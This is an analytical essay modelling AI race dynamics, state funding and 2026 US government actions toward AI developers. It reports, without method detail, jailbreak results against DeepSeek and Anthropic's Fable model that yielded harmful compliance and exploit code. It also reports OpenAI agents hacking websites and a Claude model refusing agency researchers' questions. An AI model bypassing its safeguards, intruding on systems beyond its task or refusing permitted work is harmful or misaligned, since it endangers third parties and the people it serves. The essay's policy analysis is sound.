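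These critics are not independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China article and the forthcoming paper on which Transformer based much of its account. Public documents are also a limited guide to a secretive government, and some of the evidence dates from before state investors bought into DeepSeek.

Contributors to Lawfare also question the race metaphor. Like Graylin, they doubt there is a finish line, and they add that racing ahead often speeds up the competitors who copy the leader. If so, pressing ahead raises q for the next round, a drawback the decision rule leaves out.

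Anthropic's paper contains the fullest reply. Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and mass data collection to repress people in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek's models, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. More capable AI would make both easier. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a well-known technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models.

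That last figure is about misuse, and a model that refuses bad requests could still pursue aims its developers did not intend. But the figure undercuts the assumption in several race models that both sides are equally careful. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of holding these beliefs with religious confidence and refusing to consider contrary evidence. The charge is unfair to the claims about Xinjiang, which are matters of fact, but it has more force against the paper's prediction that whoever leads in 2028 will shape the rules for everyone.

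Both sides can be right about much of this because they are often answering different questions. In the decision rule, q is the chance that the rival advances, whatever its reasons. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a Chinese company could build a dangerous system while officials in Beijing focused mainly on using AI in factories. The critics' evidence about Beijing's aims therefore lowers q less than they suggest. It is more relevant to whether Beijing would agree to hold its companies back, since the Chinese government would give up less by agreeing if it has no settled plan to reach AGI first.

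The framing could also become accurate because people believe it. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the framing takes hold.

Under this rule, a small push could be enough to start a race. Suppose that both governments think a system is 80% likely to be safe, that both put q at 0.3 and R at 10, and that the other values are as before. Both thresholds are 0.84, so both wait. Then a year of alarming speeches raises Washington's q to 0.5. Its threshold falls to 0.77, and it goes ahead. Once Beijing sees this, its own q rises to nearly 1, its threshold falls to nearly zero, and it goes ahead too. The people who made the speeches could then point to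 a real Chinese race. With these numbers, evidence that brought Washington's q back below about 0.43 would have prevented the race, but only if it had arrived before Washington moved.

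## What state funding does to the cost of advancing

Governments that believe they are in a race usually spend money on it. The money can lower K, the cost of advancing, or raise V, the gain from advancing safely. Either change lowers p*, the threshold for proceeding, by an amount that depends on s, the share of the catastrophic loss D that the developer counts. The table uses the simple rule for a developer with no rival, p* = (K + sD) / (V + sD), with D = 100.

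| Share of the loss counted (s) | No support (K = 2, V = 10) | Subsidy removes the cost (K = 0, V = 10) | Contracts also raise the gain (K = 0, V = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Removing the cost lowers the threshold by K / (V + sD). The reduction is 2/20 for a developer that counts a tenth of the loss, but only 2/110 for one that counts all of it, because a saving of 2 is small next to a possible loss of 100. Subsidies therefore lower the threshold most for the developers that are least careful to begin with, and a ministry that awards grants on technical merit can't easily tell how careful a developer is.

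State funding can also make a developer more patient. Suppose a developer with s = 0.1 and K = 2 sees a 50% chance that a rival will advance, and coming second would ruin it, a loss of 10. Its threshold is (2 + 10 − 5)/20, or 0.35. If the state pays K and promises several years of funding, so that the loss from coming second falls to 2, the threshold rises to (10 − 1)/20, or 0.45. The developer is more careful even though advancing costs it less, because it no longer has to win to survive. This works only if the officials who provide the money don't pass on their own fear of the rival.

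A grant for safety testing lowers K like any other grant, but it can also raise p. None of the spending totals below separates safety work from other spending, so it is hard to say how much state money has this effect.

### The soft budget constraint

State support can affect a developer that has not received any money. In the 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies kept making losses but hardly ever closed, because the state covered the losses with subsidies, tax relief, easy credit or higher official prices. A business that has to close if it keeps spending more than it earns faces a hard budget constraint. Kornai said the state firms had a soft budget constraint, because their spending did not have to match their earnings. He set out the idea at length in *Economics of Shortage* (1980).

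Most of the effect comes from what managers expect. A manager who is confident that the ministry will pay if a project fails has less reason to ask whether the project is worth starting. Kornai thought this helped explain why socialist firms always wanted more investment and more materials than the economy could supply.

In the decision rule, K is the cost the developer expects to bear. If the full cost is 2 and the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that the state will cover it, K is 0.5. With s = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.60 to about 0.53, even though the state has spent nothing. K covers only the developer's own costs. If the developer also expected the state to pay for harm to other people, s would be lower.

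A sensible government may find it difficult to stop funding a project that it should never have started, a problem Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modelled in 1995. Suppose a ministry has spent 6 on a national AI laboratory, finishing the laboratory's AI model will take another 3, and the finished model is worth 4. The project as a whole loses 5, but once the 6 is spent, the ministry gains by paying 3 to get 4. A laboratory director who foresees this can start projects that the ministry would have refused if it had known the full cost. Dewatripont and Maskin argued that many separate lenders can be stricter than one large one, because a project that overruns then needs a new lender, which makes it less profitable to rescue.

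Private budgets can be soft too. While Liang Wenfeng was DeepSeek's only funder, only his wealth and patience limited its losses, and investors who have put billions into a laboratory face the same temptation as the ministry in the example. A state adds more money and a reason to pay that has nothing to do with profit. No government is yet well known to have rescued a leading AI developer, so how soft state-backed budgets are is a guess.

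### American contracts, land and power

The US government spends little on AI directly compared with private investors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI grants, contracts and flexible research agreements between 2013 and 2024. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

Most of the federal money also goes to people who don't build frontier models. Grants made up $15.9 billion of the total, and by 2024 the health department and the National Science Foundation each provided about 40% of them. Contracts and flexible agreements came to only $810 million in 2024, and the Defense Department provided 74% of that.

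These figures end before the best-known deals, the contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. Together they could total $800 million, about as much as all federal AI contracts and flexible agreements in 2024. That is a big change for the Pentagon but a very small one for the companies. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). If K = 2 represented that $420 billion, subtracting $800 million would lower K to 1.996 and the threshold at s = 0.1 from 0.60 to 0.5998.

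Sometimes the developer subsidises the state. For a while federal agencies paid OpenAI $1 each for ChatGPT. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* describes a new agreement that gives them half-price usage, with no platform fee or minimum spend, until the end of 2028. OpenAI said that over a million government employees already had access and that the new deal would extend it to about 23 million people, counting state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI can't be making much on these terms, but it gains a very large group of users who will find it inconvenient to switch, which adds to V later.

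Favours that cost the Treasury almost nothing may be worth more to developers than cash. In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) says the Trump administration ordered agencies to weaken environmental protections and permitting requirements so that companies could build data centres. Chen objects to calling this plain deregulation, because the administration is also running very large government projects. President Biden had already ordered agencies in January 2025 to lease federal land for data centres and speed up their permits, but his order asked for clean energy, strong cybersecurity and high labour standards in return.

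Delay is part of K, the cost of advancing, so a faster permit lowers K. If a data centre would earn $3 billion a year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, opening it a year earlier would be worth more than all four Pentagon contracts combined. Totals of public spending on AI don't include this kind of benefit.

### Intel, Nvidia and the OpenAI offer

The government has also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to buy an $8.9 billion stake in Intel at $20.47 a share. Intel makes chips rather than AI models, but President Trump has defended the deal as something he might repeat with AI developers.

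Hardly any of this support was new. Intel announced that $5.7 billion would come from grants it had already won under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from an award for secure military chips. The government also bought the shares below the market price, so Intel's shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money that officials had already awarded it. In return, Intel was certain to receive the money, and the government dropped its rights to share profits on an earlier $2.2 billion and to claw that money back if Intel broke its commitments. Dropping the claw-back softened Intel's budget constraint in Kornai's sense.

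Board papers from a shareholder lawsuit help to explain why Intel agreed. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board was also advised in the papers to consider the benefit of a friend in the administration, including help with customers. The full meeting notes remain sealed.

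That advice is about V. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reported that some analysts expected companies seeking the president's favour to order more of Intel's chips. If they were right, the stake helped Intel more by increasing orders than by providing cash.

The government now has a large financial gain of its own to protect. Its holding was worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in Intel's shares cut it to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government can also lose money on shares, as it did on General Motors, where it lost roughly $10 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government, said that a referee with a personal stake in the teams creates many problems, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns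 stakes in 41 private businesses*.

Published totals for these stakes differ because they measure different things at different dates. CBS News, using Cato's analysis, counts 41 companies. Mint counts 43 deals, some only for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. In February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the government's commitments at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel. The Council on Foreign Relations later put the total at around $30 billion. Mint's breakdown covers chips, minerals and quantum computing, and includes no company that builds large AI models.

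Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, could be next. Semafor reported that Trump has raised the idea of a stake privately, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (1 December 2026). But the government has no unpaid grants to Nvidia that it could convert into a stake, and Nvidia doesn't need government money. A stake would give Washington a share of the profits from AI but wouldn't lower any costs.

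OpenAI is a closer case because it builds frontier models. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its talks with the government in July. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, the 5% stake under discussion would have been worth about $43 billion, nearly five times what the government put into Intel. The proposal was part of a wider plan to let Americans share in the profits of AI. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that the proposal raised questions about conflicts with the government's role as regulator.

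A donated stake brings the developer no capital. By itself, it takes 5% of V from the existing owners, which raises the threshold slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, in the example with K = 2 and s = 0.1. If officials responded by making permits and power easier to get, and K fell from 2 to 1, the threshold would drop to 0.56. So the gift could make OpenAI more or less cautious, depending on what it received in return.

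By early December 2026, no deal for the US government to take a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic had been announced. When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take such stakes, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had held no talks about a stake as of July, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, and CBS News's account of the government's holdings does not include OpenAI. A deal has probably become less likely since the summer. The administration made its earlier deals without asking Congress, and DeHaven expects the Democrats, who will control Congress in 2027, to investigate them.

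### Guidance funds and state shareholders in China

Chinese governments invest on a much larger scale, mainly through guidance funds. These are venture capital funds that national and local authorities set up to buy shares in young companies in favoured industries. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research brief, reports that the funds invested $912 billion across all such industries over a decade, and compares the yearly amount with US government spending on all its industrial policies.

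*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares state funds with private ones. State funds spread their money over more of the country and picked AI firms that looked weaker at the time of investment, but those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Of the AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71% got the state's first.

State money can therefore cut a firm's costs by more than the sum invested, because it makes the rest of its funding easier to raise. The faster growth is harder to interpret, because officials may have spotted good firms that private investors in Beijing and Shanghai had overlooked, or the state's backing may have brought the firms customers they would not otherwise have won. According to the brief, it is unclear whether the innovation justifies the cost.

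Other research on the state as an investor is mixed. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) found that ventures did worse when the fund's manager was wholly government-owned, although some state ownership seemed to help companies through China's heavily regulated process for listing shares. The experts cited in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) saw apparently unlimited funding as one of China's main assets in AI. The same paper warns of poor investments, a bubble and state funds crowding out more professional investors, and notes that AI funding fell sharply in 2019 as investors became stricter. The apparently unlimited funding fits Kornai's idea of a soft budget constraint, but the speed of the 2019 fall suggests that the constraint isn't entirely soft.

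DeepSeek, by contrast, built R1 before it had any outside investors. The state's share of its second round is about 28.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), a large sum but not necessarily a subsidy. Buying shares lowers a company's costs only if the state pays a higher price or accepts worse terms than other investors would. The round had so many other investors that DeepSeek could probably have raised most of the money without the state.

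The national AI fund seems to have got better terms than the other investors, since it was exempt from the first-round restrictions. DeepSeek may have wanted official goodwill more than the fund's money.

Stanford HAI lists 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. These counts are a poor measure of how much states help with computing because they ignore the size of each machine. A dozen modest public machines may add less computing power than one big commercial data centre, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

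### Why the totals don't match

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at 23 times China's, and estimates that state-backed guidance funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, repeats Stanford's warning that reported private investment and state-backed finance are not directly comparable.

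A rough adjustment for state funding is still possible. China's private investment in 2025 was about $12.4 billion, one twenty-third of the American $285.9 billion. The guidance funds' $184 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year if spread evenly over 24 years, or about $18 billion a year if nearly all of it fell in the last ten. Adding these to the private figure gives China between $20 billion and $31 billion, which cuts the American lead from 23 times to between 9 and 14 times.

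The adjustment assumes that the funds kept investing at their old pace, and it may count some money twice where state and private investors shared a round. It will also go out of date quickly, because DeepSeek's second round alone, at $15.8 billion, was larger than the Chinese private total for 2025.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $20.4 billion, United States, 2013–24 | Federal AI grants, contracts and research agreements | Land, permits, share purchases, anything after 2024 |
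| $285.9 billion, United States, 2025 | Private investment in AI | Technology companies' own building |
| About $420 billion, United States, 2025 | AI infrastructure that large technology companies built | Money raised by younger AI companies |
| $184 billion, China, 2000–2023 | Guidance funds' investment in AI firms | Subsidised computing, local tax breaks |
| $912 billion, China, one decade | Guidance funds' investment in every industry | The same forms of help |
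| $3.7 billion, Europe, 2013–24 | Public AI contracts | Grants |

The European figure understates spending by omitting grants, but it also overstates spending because it often records the maximum value of a contract rather than what the government paid.

The most useful number for the decision rule would be the share of a developer's costs that the state pays, but none of these totals provides it. On the available evidence, that share looks very small for the leading American developers. It is larger for many small Chinese AI firms, but they are not the firms most likely to build a dangerous system. DeepSeek's share is worth tracking because DeepSeek is one of the firms that could build such a system.

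### Sovereign AI

Many other governments now fund what they call sovereign AI. Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about the AI systems within its borders. Governments usually want it to rely less on foreign suppliers and to keep access to AI if a dispute or an export control cuts those suppliers off. Foreign users of Anthropic's best models briefly lost access in this way.

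The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans. Saudi Arabia announced Project Transcendence in November 2024, promising $100 billion, and *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) describes its aim as reaching the forefront of AI among regional competitors. In the United Arab Emirates, the government-funded Technology Innovation Institute built the Falcon models. These countries mainly want to lead their region. Stanford HAI counted only three public AI supercomputers in the Middle East and North Africa by 2025, so much of the promised money had not yet produced computing capacity.

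British spending looks more like procurement. The UK signed 738 public AI contracts worth $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2024, an average of about $2.2 million, and half were worth less than $500,000. Contracts of that size are too small to pay for training a frontier model. Germany committed $505 million and France $320 million over the same period, though France's figure in particular is a poor measure of its model developers' funding, because they raise their money elsewhere.

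South Korea and Japan pay more directly for domestic models. In August 2025 the South Korean science ministry chose five teams to build national models and asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. That target implies a plan to follow the leaders closely rather than overtake them. Since 2024, Japan's industry ministry has helped domestic developers with computing costs through its GENIAC programme. A 2025 Japanese law also set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister to promote AI research and use.

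Wanting independence changes V and R. A country that wants to lead loses a lot if a rival gets there first, but one that wants a dependable supply loses much less, because its hospitals and tax offices can use a model a year or two behind the best. The table uses K = 2, q = 0.5 and sD = 50 for both countries, and the version of the rule in which the rival's system is safe.

| Aim | V | R | Threshold p* |
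|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the world | 20 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Depending less on others | 10 | 5 | 0.83 |

The higher threshold doesn't mean that small countries can be trusted with a dangerous system. The table assumes that each country counts half of the world's loss. South Koreans are less than 1% of the world's population, and a government that counted only its own people (s = 0.01) would have a threshold of about 0.05 with the independence-seeking V and R. The main reassurance is that such a country doesn't need the riskiest systems to get what it wants. If it funded a frontier laboratory anyway, perhaps for prestige, it would worsen the unilateralist's curse by adding another decision-maker.

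Sovereign programmes may also lower foreign companies' costs. OpenAI has announced national partnerships for its Stargate data-centre project with the UAE, the UK, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway, and Nvidia builds what it calls AI factories with local phone companies. Where a host government contributes land, power or money, the American company's cost of advancing, K, falls. The host gets computers on its own soil but still depends on foreign chips, and often on foreign models.

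### Frontier work or wider use

Most of the evidence suggests that state funding has mainly spread the use of existing AI systems rather than brought dangerous ones closer. The American companies at the frontier got there on private money, and so did DeepSeek with R1.

In China, provincial governments have put much of their effort into persuading ordinary businesses to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) identified 3,231 Chinese policies with AI-related keywords from 2011 to 2020, when local governments were offering businesses cash subsidies and tax relief to adopt AI. The paper uses the number of policies in a province to help explain how much its start-ups invested in AI. This method depends on the incentives having worked, so it isn't independent evidence that they did. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024,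 which fits this emphasis on adoption, although cheap manufacturing and an ageing workforce would have encouraged the use of robots without any AI policy.

Europe offers a rough test of whether public computing produces models. The number of public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44 between 2018 and 2025. The region's total of published models grew about fivefold over the same years, from 127 to 666, while the American total grew nearly sevenfold, from 237 to 1,618. Public machines on their own did not close the gap with the United States. But the totals count a small language model the same as the most advanced system, and some of the European machines are too new to have had much effect.

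Falcon is the best counterexample to the decision rule's assumption that any developer can find the money for K if the gain is large enough. The UAE had little private AI industry, but state money produced models that competed with American and French ones in 2023. A government can decide whether a laboratory exists at all where private investors are scarce, while in California, where they are plentiful, it mostly decides how quickly the data centres get built.

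Support for wider use can still reach frontier developers indirectly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a company that provides a general-purpose AI model and smaller firms that pay to adapt it. When the government subsidises computing, the provider's profits always rise. The smaller firms' profits fall under some cost conditions, because they pay more for data preparation and for running the model than they save on adapting it. A computing subsidy meant to help local start-ups could therefore benefit the company whose model they rent more reliably than the start-ups themselves, and that company may spend the extra profit on training a stronger model.

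## When governments slow developers down

Officials who can speed up an AI developer can usually hold it back too. An agency that buys a company's software can insist on testing it first, a commerce department can block its exports, and intelligence services may know things about foreign hackers that the company doesn't. Officials also have reason to fear an AI system that escapes human control, which would threaten their own authority as well as everyone's safety.

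When officials hold a veto, the developer can release a system only if both sides accept the risk, so the higher of the two thresholds applies. The table uses the version of the rule in which the rival's system could also cause the catastrophe, with V = 10, D = 100, K = 0 and q = 0.5. The developer counts a tenth of the loss and would lose 10 by coming second, which gives it a threshold of 0.25. The officials count three tenths of the loss.

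| Officials' loss if the rival gets there first (R) | Officials' threshold | Threshold that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the officials count three times as much of the loss as the developer does, but they fear the rival so much that they would still approve anything the developer wanted to release. Giving such officials a veto has no effect, and they may use their other powers to push the developer forward.

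A veto also catches developers' mistakes only if officials don't make the same ones. In the earlier group of five developers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, a reviewer that judged each system separately and approved 30% of the dangerous ones would cut the chance of at least one release from 41% to about 14%. A reviewer that relied on the developers' own test results would reduce it much less.

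### The export order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with few safeguards, went to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity, and Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department put both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

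Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says its own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

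The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

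Officials probably wanted both to reduce danger and to gain an advantage. Reuters describes a fear in Washington that military intelligence users in China or Russia would misuse advanced models, which would explain why the order was based on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American criminals would have kept their access. Lutnick presented the end of the controls as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). Neither the order nor the published terms of the settlement limited what Anthropic could train next.

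A developer that expects an order like this has a reason to test more thoroughly before release, because a recall is one of the costs in K. But officials gave Anthropic no written reasons, so other developers can't tell which precautions would spare them the same treatment. Anthropic complained that the standard, applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new releases. Any company might say that about its own product, but Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

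### Review before release

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using classified tests of how well the models can hack. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The White House ruled out any compulsory licence.

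Worry about losing the American lead over China influenced the length of the review. Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes his explanation that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The earlier version allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Tech Policy Press recalled that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines.

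If Graylin is right that Chinese models trail by two to three months, a 90-day review would take up the whole lead, and a 30-day review would take up a third to a half of it. The developer would lose less of its lead than that, because it can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one. The review delays sales and wider use much more than it delays research.

The review covers only some of the dangers, because models qualify for it based on their hacking ability and the order contains no test for misalignment. These dangers overlap, since a system trying to escape its developers' control would probably need to break into computers, but a model could pass a hacking test and still be unreliable in other ways.

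Companies soon had reason to doubt that the review was voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI objected to making such access rules the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The government's purpose was mainly to reduce danger, since its request concerned the models' advanced capabilities, but choosing the first customers also lets officials decide who benefits from those capabilities.

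The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary preapproval system in practice, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion. Just Security had pointed out that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress that the June order doesn't claim, and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it. Both points can be true, because a company that depends on the same government for contracts, building permits and export approval may not want to test its legal right to refuse.

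The administration finalised the details of its framework for testing AI models by early August and kept them secret. Neither officials nor companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model and found the process productive. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

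Secrecy limits how much the review can calm a race. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing lasts only if each side can see the other's speed, so an American delay that Beijing can't see won't reassure it. Stratfor, by contrast, complained that the restrictions would slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. If officials published the rules and waiting times, Chinese officials and American critics could check whether the delays were long enough to matter.

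### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In another dispute, the government tried to remove a developer's limits. The Defense Department wanted its 2025 contract with Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, gives the dates and describes what followed.

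Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked the first designation, which Hegseth had used to order defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judge found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

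The appeals court's majority accepted that unreliability alone could make a supplier a security risk, whatever its motives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an active operation could lead to deaths. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider.

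Seventeen former national security officials backed the request in a brief, arguing that companies will be reluctant to adopt any safeguard the Pentagon might dislike. They also warned that the ruling could lead the government to lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

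The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected officials, not a supplier's managers, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. That case is stronger against the surveillance exception, where the disagreement is about rights and the law, than against the weapons exception. Anthropic defended the weapons exception by arguing that today's models aren't reliable enough, which is a claim about p, and winning a contract dispute wouldn't make them more reliable.

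Losing the contract cost Anthropic little directly. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate the company reported in February, and that rate passed $47 billion in May. The larger effect may be on competitors, which have seen that a company can lose its place as a supplier for limiting military use. If they drop similar limits, they advance with a lower p than they would otherwise have chosen.

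| US action in 2026 | Less danger or more advantage? | Main effect in the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | Both: less foreign misuse and a protected lead | K up |
| Voluntary review of new models | Both: less danger from hacking, with a shorter wait to protect the lead | K up a little; p up if the tests find faults |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Mostly less danger | K up through lost sales |
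| Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | Mostly more advantage | p down if developers drop safeguards |

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. By September, CBS News had reported that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed.

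On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

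Someone who believed the danger was that serious might ask why these companies didn't stop. The companies can give the convenient answer that their competitors would go ahead anyway. A government can lower q for all the companies in its territory at once, but lowering it for companies abroad requires an agreement between governments.

Trump declined to use that power. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls,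 an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

The accord includes something close to Amodei's first proposal but neither of the other two. It doesn't say when a company should stop training or hold back a model. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies don't have to publish the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that they choose their own auditors and that there is no common testing method. If the audits find faults that companies then fix, p will rise. But without penalties, the accord doesn't change s, the share of the loss that a developer counts.

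Banks face firmer demands than AI developers do. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Eurozone regulators already had legal power over the banks, while almost nobody in Washington has comparable power over the companies whose models might carry out the attacks.

Trump followed up by creating the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it formally adopted its charter that month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Semafor). On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed that each would have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The companies will also aim for their board committees to review compliance by the end of January.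 Trump still maintains that nobody can put the brakes on AI development, iDNES.cz reported on 4 December.

### The dialogue with Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed accidents and military use more than speed, so their talks may not yet be a better way to lower q. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a regular AI dialogue.

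An incident channel between China and the United States could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would persuade the other that it hadn't attacked on purpose. The channel will be of limited use until both sides settle what counts as an incident and who answers a call.

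Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Sharing tests could raise p on both sides without either having to slow down, which makes it easier to agree on than a pause.

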